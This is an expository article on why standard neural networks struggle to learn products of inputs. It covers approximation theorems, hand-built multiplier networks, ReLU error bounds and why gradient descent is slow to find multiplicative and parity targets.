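# Why standard neural networks struggle to learn products of inputs, and how testing outside the training range exposes it

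## What a product asks of a network made of sums

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The simplest widely used kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), or standard network. It takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Neither operation multiplies one input by another, but many quantities people want to predict are products. Force is mass times acceleration, and a rectangle's area is width times height. The rate of many chemical reactions is proportional to the product of two concentrations, and the dot product, a common way to compare two lists of numbers, is a sum of products.

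A standard network trained on enough pairs of numbers and their products will usually predict the products of new pairs from the same range quite well, but it rarely learns multiplication itself. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, observe that neural networks can approximate complex functions but struggle with exact arithmetic, and that on simple arithmetic problems they systematically fail on ranges of numbers absent from their training. This failure is easy to overlook because ordinary tests draw their new examples from the training range, where a formula with no multiplication can score very well.

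### The network and its training

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer of h units. Unit number j computes a weighted sum

s_j = w_j1·x1 + w_j2·x2 + c_j

and applies the activation function σ to it. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

ŷ = v_0 + v_1·σ(s_1) + … + v_h·σ(s_h).

The w's and v's are weights, except for v_0, which is a constant offset, or bias, like the c's. A deeper network repeats the step, using the outputs of one layer as inputs to the next. These formulas only multiply inputs by weights, which are constant once training ends, so the network may multiply x1 by 0.7 or −2, but never by x2.

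One common activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Others are the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh, which does the same for −1 to 1, and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The activation function is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without it, a network of any depth computes v_0 + v_1·x1 + v_2·x2, whose graph is a flat plane. With ReLU, the graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

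Networks that predict numbers are usually trained to minimize squared loss, the average of (ŷ − y)² over the training examples, where ŷ is the network's prediction and y is the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. At each step it computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The starting weights are random, set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can end with different weights.

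This leaves two separate questions about any target function, whether some setting of the weights computes it and whether gradient descent finds such a setting. The answers can differ even for trivial targets. A ReLU network can compute the identity function, which returns its input, exactly for every number, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained 100 ReLU networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5. Training did not find the exact solution, and over the integers from −1000 to 1000, the networks' average error was about 17% of the error from always answering zero.

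The gap also appears inside the training range. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, so it cannot match a curve such as x² exactly, and for any given number of pieces there is a minimum worst-case error. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks of eight widths on x², with three seeds for each, and compared each network's worst-case error with the minimum for the same number of pieces. The networks' errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times that minimum.

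### What the universal approximation theorem promises

The question about existence has a famous general answer. Pick any continuous function f, any closed and bounded region K of the input space, and any tolerance ε > 0. The universal approximation theorem states that some network g with a single hidden layer satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

Berzal (2026) traces the theorem's development, with proofs, in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. George Cybenko proved a version for sigmoid-shaped activation functions, and Ken-ichi Funahashi independently reached a similar result. Kurt Hornik extended the theorem to any activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Moshe Leshno and colleagues then showed that, for continuous activation functions, the theorem holds if and only if the function is not a polynomial. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and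 GELU all meet this condition.

For multiplication, this means that some network stays within 0.001 of x1·x2 at every point where both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and another does so where both lie between −1,000 and 1,000. The theorem does not guarantee one network for all numbers. The restriction to a bounded region matters because many proofs, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, rely on a property that continuous functions have on such regions: a single step size keeps the function's change below a chosen tolerance everywhere. Multiplication lacks this property on the whole plane, since raising x1 by 0.01 changes the product by 0.01·x2, which grows without limit as x2 grows. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states that the theorem provides "no extrapolation beyond K", where K is the bounded region.

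*A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) notes that even inside K, the required number of hidden units could be arbitrarily large. For a well-behaved class of functions, Andrew Barron showed that the root-mean-square error need not exceed C/√H with H hidden units, where C depends on the function. Making that bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many units. Berzal stresses that approximation theorems don't establish whether gradient descent will find the right weights, or whether a network that fits a finite set of examples will do well on others.

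### Why a product is not a sum

When x2 is 1, raising x1 from 1 to 2 raises the product by 1. When x2 is 2, the same change in x1 raises the product by 2. No function of the form f(x1) + g(x2) can do this, however complicated f and g are, because raising x1 from 1 to 2 changes the sum by f(2) − f(1), whatever x2 is.

The four corners of the square give a compact proof. For any function F, compute

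F(2,2) − F(2,1) − F(1,2) + F(1,1).

If F is a sum f(x1) + g(x2), every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is 0. For the product, the result is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. Under the definition in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), two variables interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions, the test is the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x1∂x2, which measures how fast the effect of x1 changes as x2 changes. It equals 0 everywhere for a sum and 1 everywhere for x1·x2. Conversely, any function without an interaction between two variables is a sum of two parts, each of which ignores one of them.

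So a product contains an interaction, but for many ranges of inputs most of it is something much simpler.

### The running example

Two inputs are enough to show the difficulty of learning a product. Let y = x1·x2, with x1 and x2 drawn independently and uniformly from the interval from 1 to 2. Madsen and Johansen train on this range and test on 2 to 6 by default, but in a harder task where the network must also select and add up the right entries from a list of 100 numbers.

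Measure each input from its mean: a = x1 − 1.5 and b = x2 − 1.5. Both deviations run from −0.5 to 0.5. Multiplying out (1.5 + a)(1.5 + b) gives

y = 2.25 + 1.5(a + b) + ab.

The first two terms form a plane, which in the original inputs is 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 2.25. Any standard network without activation functions could compute it. The last term, ab, is the interaction term. It is positive when both inputs lie on the same side of their means and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

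How much does each part matter? A uniform variable on an interval of length 1 has variance 1/12, which gives:

- variance of the plane: 1.5² × (1/12 + 1/12) = 0.375
- variance of ab: 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144, or about 0.0069
- variance of y: 0.375 + 0.0069, or about 0.382

The variances add because the plane and the interaction term ab are uncorrelated. ab is also uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone or x2 alone, so replacing the plane with another sum f(x1) + g(x2) would not improve the fit.

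The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of y. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that guess scores below 0. The plane scores 0.375/0.382, or about 0.98. Its largest error on the square is 0.25, at the corners, where it gives 0.75 instead of 1 and 3.75 instead of 4.

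The split depends on the inputs as well as on the formula. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that x1·x2 is a pure interaction only when the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Otherwise each input on its own explains part of the variance. For two independent inputs with the same mean m and variance s², the plane's share is 2m²/(2m² + s²), which produces very different numbers for different ranges:

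| Range of both inputs | Share of variance in the best plane | Share in the interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) ran the case in the second row through an algorithm that assigns as much as possible to single variables and only the remainder to the interaction. It also produced two straight-line effects and a checkerboard-like remainder. Madsen and Johansen found that none of the special multiplying units they compared could learn their task from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. They left the cause open, but an interaction as faint as the one in the last row is a plausible cause.

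### Why a good in-range score proves little

For inputs between 1 and 2, a model that has learned no multiplication at all can still have an R² of 0.98 on fresh examples. The interaction term accounts for only 1/55 of the total variance, so a network with an R² of 0.99 may still miss more than half of that term's variance, and one with an R² of 0.999 may miss about 5%. The plane that fits this range so well gives 15.75 at x1 = x2 = 6, where the product is 36.

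A network that captures the interaction within the training range still might not have learned to multiply. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that for any bounded training range, infinitely many functions agree to within a given tolerance inside it and differ without limit outside it. One of their examples compares x², a number multiplied by itself, with the exponential 4^(x−1). The two are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, and in between they differ by about 7.5% of the typical size of x². At x = 10, x² is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. If the data are noisy and come from the range 1 to 2, a low error on that range is weak evidence for one function over the other.

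Aguilar and colleagues' chemistry experiment shows the same thing with a trained network on a practical problem that involves a product. In a simple model of two reacting substances, the rate of change of one concentration is F − B·x1 − R·x1·x2, where F, B and R are constants. They trained a standard network on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2. On that range, its average error was 0.5% of the average size of the target. The plane in the running example is off by 2.8% by the same measure, so 0.5% looks like a good fit. On the rest of the square from 0 to 2, the network's error was 24.4%.

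## How sums and activation functions can imitate a product

A standard network has no way to multiply one input by another, but it can get by with squaring, because for any two numbers

x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4.

The product x1·x2 equals ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4. Both squares contain x1² and x2² when multiplied out, so subtracting one from the other cancels these terms and leaves 4·x1·x2. For 3 and 5, the formula gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15.

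A network can compute most of this identity with weighted sums. The first layer can compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the output layer can subtract a quarter of the second square from a quarter of the first. The activation functions only have to supply x², a function of one variable. None of the usual ones squares its input, so several hidden units have to approximate a parabola together. A short section of a smooth activation function such as GELU is already close to a parabola, and the network can enlarge that section. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network has to build the parabola from straight segments.

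### A multiplier made of four smooth units

Close to any point, a smooth curve looks like a straight line with a slight bend. The Taylor expansion of the activation function σ around zero expresses this as a sum of powers:

σ(z) = σ(0) + σ′(0)·z + σ″(0)·z²/2 + σ‴(0)·z³/6 + …

Here σ′(0), σ″(0) and σ‴(0) are constants, the first three derivatives of σ at zero. Only the z² term is useful for multiplying. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) showed in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that four hidden units are enough to isolate it.

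Suppose one unit receives z and another receives −z. When the network adds their outputs, the odd powers cancel:

σ(z) + σ(−z) = 2σ(0) + σ″(0)·z² + terms in z⁴ and higher.

Now let one pair of units use z = λ(x1 + x2) and another pair use z = λ(x1 − x2), where λ is a small positive number. Subtracting the difference pair from the sum pair removes 2σ(0). By the squaring identity, what remains is 4λ²σ″(0)·x1·x2, plus higher terms. Dividing by the constant in front gives the multiplier:

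x1·x2 ≈ [σ(λ(x1+x2)) + σ(−λ(x1+x2)) − σ(λ(x1−x2)) − σ(−λ(x1−x2))] / (4λ²σ″(0)).

This is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Its input weights are λ and −λ, and its output weights are ±1/(4λ²σ″(0)).

The error comes mainly from the z⁴ terms. As a fraction of the true product, it is proportional to λ²(x1² + x2²), and a GELU multiplier falls short by about λ²(x1² + x2²)/3. Dividing λ by ten therefore divides the error by about a hundred but multiplies the output weights by a hundred. The table shows this trade-off for a GELU multiplier at x1 = x2 = 2. Since x1 − x2 is zero there, only the two units that receive the sum contribute.

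| λ | Size of output weights | Contributions of the two active units | Output (correct answer: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.25 and −0.00004 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 31.3 | 8.21 and −4.32 | 3.896 |
| 0.01 | 3,133 | 64.67 and −60.67 | 3.999 |
| 0.001 | 313,329 | 628.66 and −624.66 | 3.99999 |

As λ shrinks, the answer becomes a small difference between large numbers. At λ = 0.01, a 1% error in either output weight would shift the answer by more than 0.6. Lin and colleagues point out that practical training methods cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, but they consider the approximation reasonably good when λ is about 0.1.

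The formula fails for tanh because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so each pair of units adds up to zero, and the constant σ″(0) in the denominator is also zero. The logistic sigmoid has the same problem, since σ(z) + σ(−z) always equals 1. Adding the same bias c to the input of all four units fixes this by moving the expansion to a point where the curve bends, so that σ″(c) replaces σ″(0). For tanh, the second derivative is largest in size at c = ±0.66.

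Four units can approximate the product to any accuracy on a given bounded region. Greater accuracy requires different weights but no more units, whereas the universal approximation theorem allows the network to grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks. Lin and colleagues extend the fixed-size result to every polynomial, because computing a given polynomial takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions.

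Still, λ has to stay above zero, so the multiplier approaches the exact product without reaching it. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that this kind of gap exists for nearly all activation functions in practical use. Networks of a fixed size can get arbitrarily close to some function that no network of that size computes. ReLU is an exception when closeness is measured by worst-case error.

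For GELU, there are also explicit error guarantees. Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations*, approximate a square with just two units:

x² ≈ R²·[GELU(2x/R) − 2·GELU(x/R)] / GELU″(0),

where R is a large number that plays the part of 1/λ. The linear terms cancel because one unit has twice the input weight and the other has twice the output weight. Two such squares make a product, with at most four units in a single hidden layer and at most 12 nonzero weights.

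For any ε between 0 and 1, a single network of this kind has an error of at most C³ε for every C of at least 1, as long as both inputs lie between −C and C. The bound also covers the network's derivatives, including the mixed derivative that detects an interaction. But the largest product in that region is C², so the permitted error grows faster than the product. The guarantee becomes useless once C reaches 1/ε, because the permitted error is then as large as the largest product.

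### Straight pieces and their minimum error

The four-unit formula does not work with ReLU, which lacks the curvature it relies on. ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is |z|, so the two pairs of units give |x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|. For positive inputs, this is twice the smaller input, and changing λ only rescales it.

With one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one crease to the function x², so a good fit needs many units. The error of each straight piece is easy to work out. Over an interval from a to b, with width h = b − a, the chord joining the two points on the parabola is (a + b)x − ab. It lies above the parabola by

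(a + b)x − ab − x² = (x − a)(b − x),

which is zero at both ends and reaches h²/4 in the middle. Lowering the chord by half that amount leaves it h²/8 too low at the ends and h²/8 too high in the middle.

No straight line can approximate x² on an interval [a, b] of length h with a maximum error below h²/8. Let e(x) be the difference between x² and any line, and let m be the midpoint of the interval. The line's contributions cancel in e(a) − 2e(m) + e(b), leaving a² − 2m² + b², which equals h²/2. If the error never exceeds E in size, this sum is at most 4E, so E is at least h²/8.

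Suppose a network approximates x² between −3 and 3 with 12 straight pieces. The widest piece determines the worst-case error, so it is best to make them all equal, at 0.5 wide. Chords of that width miss the parabola by up to 0.0625, and lowering each chord by 0.03125 halves the maximum error to 0.03125. No network with 12 pieces can do better, however it was trained. The minimum error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of pieces, so making it a hundred times smaller takes ten times as many pieces.

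All the networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² stayed above this minimum. In 23 of 24 runs, the trained network had a larger worst-case error than the same number of equal chords, which require no training.

Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with 12 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced points. The error fell from 0.399 with 5 points to 0.052 with 150, but the number of creases the network meaningfully used rose only from 10 to 12, the most that 12 units can make. Nearly all of the improvement came from putting the creases in better places.

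The same arithmetic gives an error bound for the running example, in which both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The sum x1 + x2 runs from 2 to 4 and the difference x1 − x2 from −1 to 1, so both intervals have length 2. If the network approximates each square with n equal pieces, the error in the product is at most 1/(4n²).

With n = 1, the lowered chords are 6(x1 + x2) − 8.5 for the square of the sum and 0.5 for the square of the difference. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives 1.5(x1 + x2) − 2.25, the same plane that had an R² of 0.98 and a largest error of 0.25. With n = 16, the largest error is below 0.001. This takes 31 hidden units: 15 for the creases in each square's approximation and one that stays active over the whole training range to supply the remaining plane.

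### Building the parabola by folding

A ReLU network with many layers can make pieces much more cheaply, because each layer can double the number made by the layers before it. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used this to approximate x² for x between 0 and 1. The building block is a single tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back:

g(x) = 2x for x below 1/2, and g(x) = 2(1 − x) from 1/2 upward.

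Three ReLU units compute g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1). If a second layer applies g to the output of the first, the result has two teeth, because g(x) passes through every value between 0 and 1 twice, once rising and once falling. A third layer makes four teeth. After s layers, the function g_s is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth.

The approximation starts from the line x, which meets the parabola at 0 and 1 and lies 1/4 too high in the middle. Subtracting g_1(x)/4 lowers the middle onto the parabola and leaves the ends where they are. The result is two chords of width 1/2, each too high by up to 1/16 at its own midpoint. The parabola bends equally everywhere, so the two excesses are identical, and a single sawtooth with two teeth corrects both. Each further step halves the width of the chords and divides the error by four. After m steps,

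f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m,

which consists of 2^m chords of width 2^(−m). By the chord formula, the largest error is h²/4 = 2^(−2m−2).

For m = 5, there are 32 chords, and the largest error is 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. At x = 0.3, the true square is 0.09 and the five sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The successive approximations are 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375, 0.090625 and 0.090234.

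*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the network m hidden layers of at most five units each, including a channel that carries x along unchanged. For m = 5, that is at most 25 units, which is no improvement on a single hidden layer, since that could reach the same error with 23 well-placed pieces, or about 23 units. The deep network has the advantage at higher accuracy. For m = 10, it reaches an error of about 0.00000024 with at most 50 units, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs more than 700.

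Yarotsky also proved that if a ReLU network has a fixed number of hidden layers, k, the number of units it needs to approximate a smooth function with error ε grows at least as fast as ε^(−1/(2k)), unless the function is a straight line or a plane. If the depth can grow, the number of units needed to approximate a product only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε.

To get from squares to products, Yarotsky used a close relative of the earlier identity, x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − x1² − x2²)/2. The squaring network accepts only numbers from 0 to 1, so inputs between −M and M need rescaling first:

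x1·x2 ≈ 2M²·[f_m(|x1 + x2|/2M) − f_m(|x1|/2M) − f_m(|x2|/2M)].

ReLU units can compute the absolute values exactly, as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The output is exactly zero whenever either input is zero, which the other approximations do not generally guarantee. With M = 2 and m = 5, the error is at most 0.004. Doubling M multiplies the error bound by four, and one more sawtooth step offsets this increase.

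### Products of many inputs

Depth matters even more when there are more than two factors. In *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) asked how many units a network needs to approximate the product of n inputs to any accuracy on a bounded region. They considered networks that have no biases and use smooth activation functions whose Taylor expansions contain all the necessary powers.

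A network with one hidden layer needs exactly 2^n hidden units to multiply n inputs. The construction generalizes the four-unit multiplier, with one unit for each way of putting plus and minus signs in front of the inputs. Two inputs need four units, and 20 inputs need 1,048,576. A proof shows that no choice of weights can reduce this number.

A deep network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes n − 1 multipliers of four units each, arranged in about log₂ n layers. Rolnick and Tegmark give an upper limit of 4n units, or 80 for 20 inputs.

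Adding a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of units needed. For example, the network can split 20 inputs into five groups of four. Multiplying the inputs within each group takes 2⁴ = 16 units per group, and multiplying the five results takes 2⁵ = 32, for a total of 112. For n inputs and k hidden layers, Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that the number of units needed grows exponentially in the kth root of n, rather than in n.

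They also trained tanh networks of various widths and depths on products of 20 inputs, each between 0 and 2. The results broadly matched the predicted trade-off between width and depth, and those for ReLU networks were similar. This was a rather coarse test of multiplication. The average product is 1, but half are below about 0.003, so the average error depends heavily on a few large products.

Later work uses the same tree with more detailed guarantees. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) combines the squaring identity with a tree of at most log₂ d layers, rounded up, to multiply d numbers between −A and A. For GELU networks, Yakovlev and Puchkin obtain a depth of order log d, with on the order of d nonzero weights.

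Their final version needs up to order d² weights because it first clips the inputs, holding very large values near a fixed limit. Clipping keeps the output and its derivatives bounded everywhere, but it also rules out correct products far outside the chosen region. The weights may also have to be enormous, since the guaranteed bound on their logarithm grows about as fast as d² log d.

### What the constructions leave open

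All of these networks multiply only within a bounded region, which their designer has to choose in advance. At x1 = x2 = 6, where the product is 36, the GELU multiplier with λ = 0.1 gives 28.9. The 31-unit ReLU network, which is accurate to 0.001 for inputs between 1 and 2, gives 19.75 because its last straight pieces continue at the same slope.

The sawtooth network built for inputs up to 2 gives 0. Every tooth is zero for inputs above 1, so f_m returns its input instead of the input's square, and the three terms cancel (24 − 12 − 12). A smaller λ, more pieces or a larger M would fix this case, but with any fixed choice the network fails at some larger inputs.

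Also, people worked out these weights by hand, and gradient descent may not find them. Rolnick and Tegmark note that some simple functions are easy to compute but exponentially hard to learn.

Ordinary training is unlikely to find a solution like the sawtooth, which needs the number of straight pieces to double at every layer. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) cites a result by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that, in networks with random starting weights, the average number of pieces depends on the total number of units and does not increase with depth. Hanin and Rolnick also observed that gradient descent has difficulty creating new pieces, so the count stays roughly the same after training.

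Milkert and colleagues therefore built this doubling into the network. Each layer computes a single tooth, and the first phase of training adjusts only the position of its peak. A network with d layers starts with 2^d pieces and cannot lose any during that phase. A second phase trains all the weights freely.

The researchers tested the method on convex functions of one input, a family that includes x², using networks with five hidden layers of four units each. These networks had errors several orders of magnitude smaller than networks of the same size that started from random weights. The small networks were therefore capable of a much better approximation, but gradient descent found it only when the researchers supplied the folding structure in advance.

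## Why gradient descent is slow to find a product

If the target is the product of two inputs among many, small changes in the weights barely reduce the loss at first, because neither input helps predict the target without the other. Gradient descent relies on such changes, so it starts slowly.

Take d independent inputs, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let y = x1·x2. The other d − 2 inputs are irrelevant. Writing E for the average over all inputs, the correlation between x1 and the target is

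E[x1·y] = E[x1²]·E[x2] = 1 × 0 = 0.

The same holds for x2, and for any function of a single input, so no input on its own helps to predict y.

### The signal at the start of training

The average squared loss is E[ŷ²] − 2E[y·ŷ] + E[y²]. If the network's outputs start close to zero, the first term is negligible, so training begins by increasing E[y·ŷ]. A hidden unit with input weights w and output weight v contributes v·E[x1x2·σ(w·x)] to E[y·ŷ], where w·x is the weighted sum w1·x1 + … + wd·xd.

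For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts gives E[x1·g(x)] = E[∂g/∂x1] for any well-behaved function g. Applying this rule to x1 and then to x2 gives

E[x1x2·σ(w·x)] = w1·E[x2·σ′(w·x)] = w1·w2·E[σ″(w·x)].

If the squares of the weights add up to 1, w·x is a standard Gaussian variable, so the last factor depends only on the activation function. It is about 0.40 for ReLU and 0.42 for GELU. For tanh it is zero unless the unit has a bias, for the same reason that the four-unit multiplier fails with tanh.

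The factor w1·w2 makes learning slow. In a random weight vector of length 1, each entry is typically about 1/√d in size, so the product of two entries is about 1/d. For a target with k factors, the same steps give the average kth derivative of σ times w1·w2·…·wk, and this product of weights is of order d^(−k/2). With 100 inputs, the weight term is about 0.1 for a single input, 0.01 for a product of two and 0.001 for a product of three.

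### How the weights grow

The slope of w1·w2 with respect to w1 is w2, so each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the other. With k factors, the rate is set by the product of the other k − 1 weights. If all the relevant weights have the same size m and suitable signs, then

dm/dt = c·m^(k−1),

where c is a constant and t is training time. The table gives the time m takes to grow from 1/√d to 1, in units of 1/c.

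| Factors in the target | 4 inputs | 100 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 50 | 5,000 |

With two factors, the weights grow exponentially and the time is ½·log d. With k ≥ 3 factors, growth is much slower at the start because m is small and the rate depends on a higher power of m, so the time is of order d^(k/2−1). With only four inputs, the number of factors has little effect on the time.

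The two-factor equations also show that training turns some units toward x1 + x2 and others toward x1 − x2, the sum and difference in the squaring identity. In a ReLU or GELU unit with a positive output weight, w1 + w2 grows and w1 − w2 shrinks, so the unit turns toward x1 + x2. The opposite happens when the output weight is negative.

These equations use exact averages, but real training estimates the gradient from examples. In the simplest version, online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD), each step uses one new example and then discards it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate the effect of the resulting noise. Over T steps of size η, random errors add up to about η√T, which must stay below about 1/√d to avoid swamping the starting weights. The useful part of the gradient needs a total training time ηT of about d^(k/2−1) when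 k is at least 3. Dividing the second condition by the first gives √T of at least d^((k−1)/2), or about d^(k−1) steps. With 100 inputs, three factors need on the order of 10,000 steps and four need a million. Two factors need only about d steps, multiplied by a power of log d.

### The information exponent

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves rates of this kind for targets that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. In its main neural-network example, the inputs x are Gaussian, the target is y = f(θ·x) plus noise, f is known, and the algorithm has to find the direction θ.

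The rates depend on the Hermite polynomials, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian. Any reasonable f is a weighted sum of these polynomials and a constant. The information exponent is the lowest degree in that sum, ignoring the constant. It is 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z, but only 1 for z³, because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z contains a linear part.

Online SGD needs slightly more than d examples when the exponent is 1. When the exponent is 2, it fails with far fewer than d·log d examples and succeeds with slightly more than d·(log d)². When the exponent k is 3 or more, it needs about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The lower limits on the number of examples assume the step size is not too large.

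Gradient descent uses nearly all of its training examples to find roughly the right direction for the weights. In experiments with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and most of the examples in each case went into this search. When they started the weights at a correlation of 0.5 with the right direction, training converged rapidly on both targets.

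A product of two inputs depends on two directions, but the squaring identity splits it into two squares, each with information exponent 2. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a bound for targets that depend on several directions of Gaussian inputs. If the target has information exponent k and the network's directions overlap with the relevant ones by at most ρ, the correlation between the network and the target is at most proportional to ρ^k. For a network with a fixed number of units, the gradient is at most of order ρ^(k−1). Random starting weights give a small ρ, so redrawing them does not remove the problem.

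### Staircases

Simpler terms in the target can make a product easier to find. Suppose y = x1 + x1·x2. Fitting the linear term soon gives some units a large weight, w1, on x1. This makes the gradient for w2, the weight on x2, large too, so w2 can grow without a long delay.

Abbe and colleagues measure this effect with the leap of a target. When every input is 1 or −1, the target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. Its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces when the products are added one at a time, in the order that keeps this number smallest. For Gaussian inputs, the products consist of Hermite polynomials, and a new input counts as many times as its degree in the product that introduces it.

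| Target | Leap | Online SGD steps, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 | 1 | d |
| x1x2 | 2 | d |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | d |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | d² |
| x1x2x3x4 | 4 | d³ |
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4 | 1 | d |

The general rule, that a leap of L takes max(d, d^(L−1)) steps, is a conjecture about fully connected networks and nearly all targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer, smooth activation functions and Gaussian inputs. Their proof assumes that the input weights are trained before the output weights and kept from growing too large. It covers sums in which each product contains the previous one and adds at least two new factors, counted in the same way.

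In their experiments, which used ordinary training, a network with 300 hidden units and 100 inputs learned a sum of products with 1, 5, 9 and 14 factors, each including all the factors of the one before. The error fell in separate drops, with long plateaus between them while the network found the next group of inputs.

Finding the right inputs is only part of the task. On x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with 50 Gaussian inputs, a network with one hidden layer quickly developed large weights on the three relevant inputs but then struggled to fit the separate terms. It could easily have represented the target, yet a five-layer network found a better fit sooner, a difference the leap does not explain.

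### Products of signs

Products are hardest to find when every input is 1 or −1. Such a product is called a parity because its sign depends only on whether an even or odd number of the multiplied inputs are −1.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a random subset of d inputs and trained a network with 10d ReLU units to predict the subset's parity. The network was large enough to represent any parity, but at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

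Their explanation relies on there being 2^d possible subsets and on any two different parities being uncorrelated. With squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the network's derivatives. Because the derivatives have limited size and the targets are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations have a limited sum, so their average over 2^d targets is small. If the mean squared length of the derivatives is at most G², the gradient's variance across the possible targets is at most G²/2^d. For d = 30, the denominator is over a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is the target.

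The theorem holds for any architecture, but it describes the gradient at fixed weights, averaged over all inputs. The impossibility results that follow from it assume that the training algorithm receives only approximate gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from specially constructed starting weights that do not depend on the target. These networks are very unlike ordinary, randomly initialized ones.

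Parities with few factors are much easier to learn. Thirty inputs have only 435 possible products of two. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on products of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of settings they tried with their main architectures, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

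The networks were not searching at random, although long plateaus often came before success. In a million runs of one task, none succeeded unusually early, as some lucky random searches would have. The weights also moved steadily while the error stayed flat. Barak and colleagues traced this movement to the gradient at the start of training. If all the starting weights are equal, this gradient is larger for relevant inputs than for irrelevant ones by about d^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging over roughly d^(k−1) examples is enough to detect the difference.

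They also studied a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each taken over a separate group of inputs. Its weights follow the growth equation above. They proved that when k is at least 3, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their proof that SGD succeeds on standard ReLU networks requires an even number of factors, special starting weights and batches of roughly d^k examples.

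### Reusing examples and other ways around the barrier

The d^(k−1) rate describes plain SGD that sees each example once. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), smoothing the loss lowers the number of examples needed to about d^(k/2) for targets that depend on one direction. With exponent k = 4 and d = 100 inputs, the number falls from about a million to 10,000.

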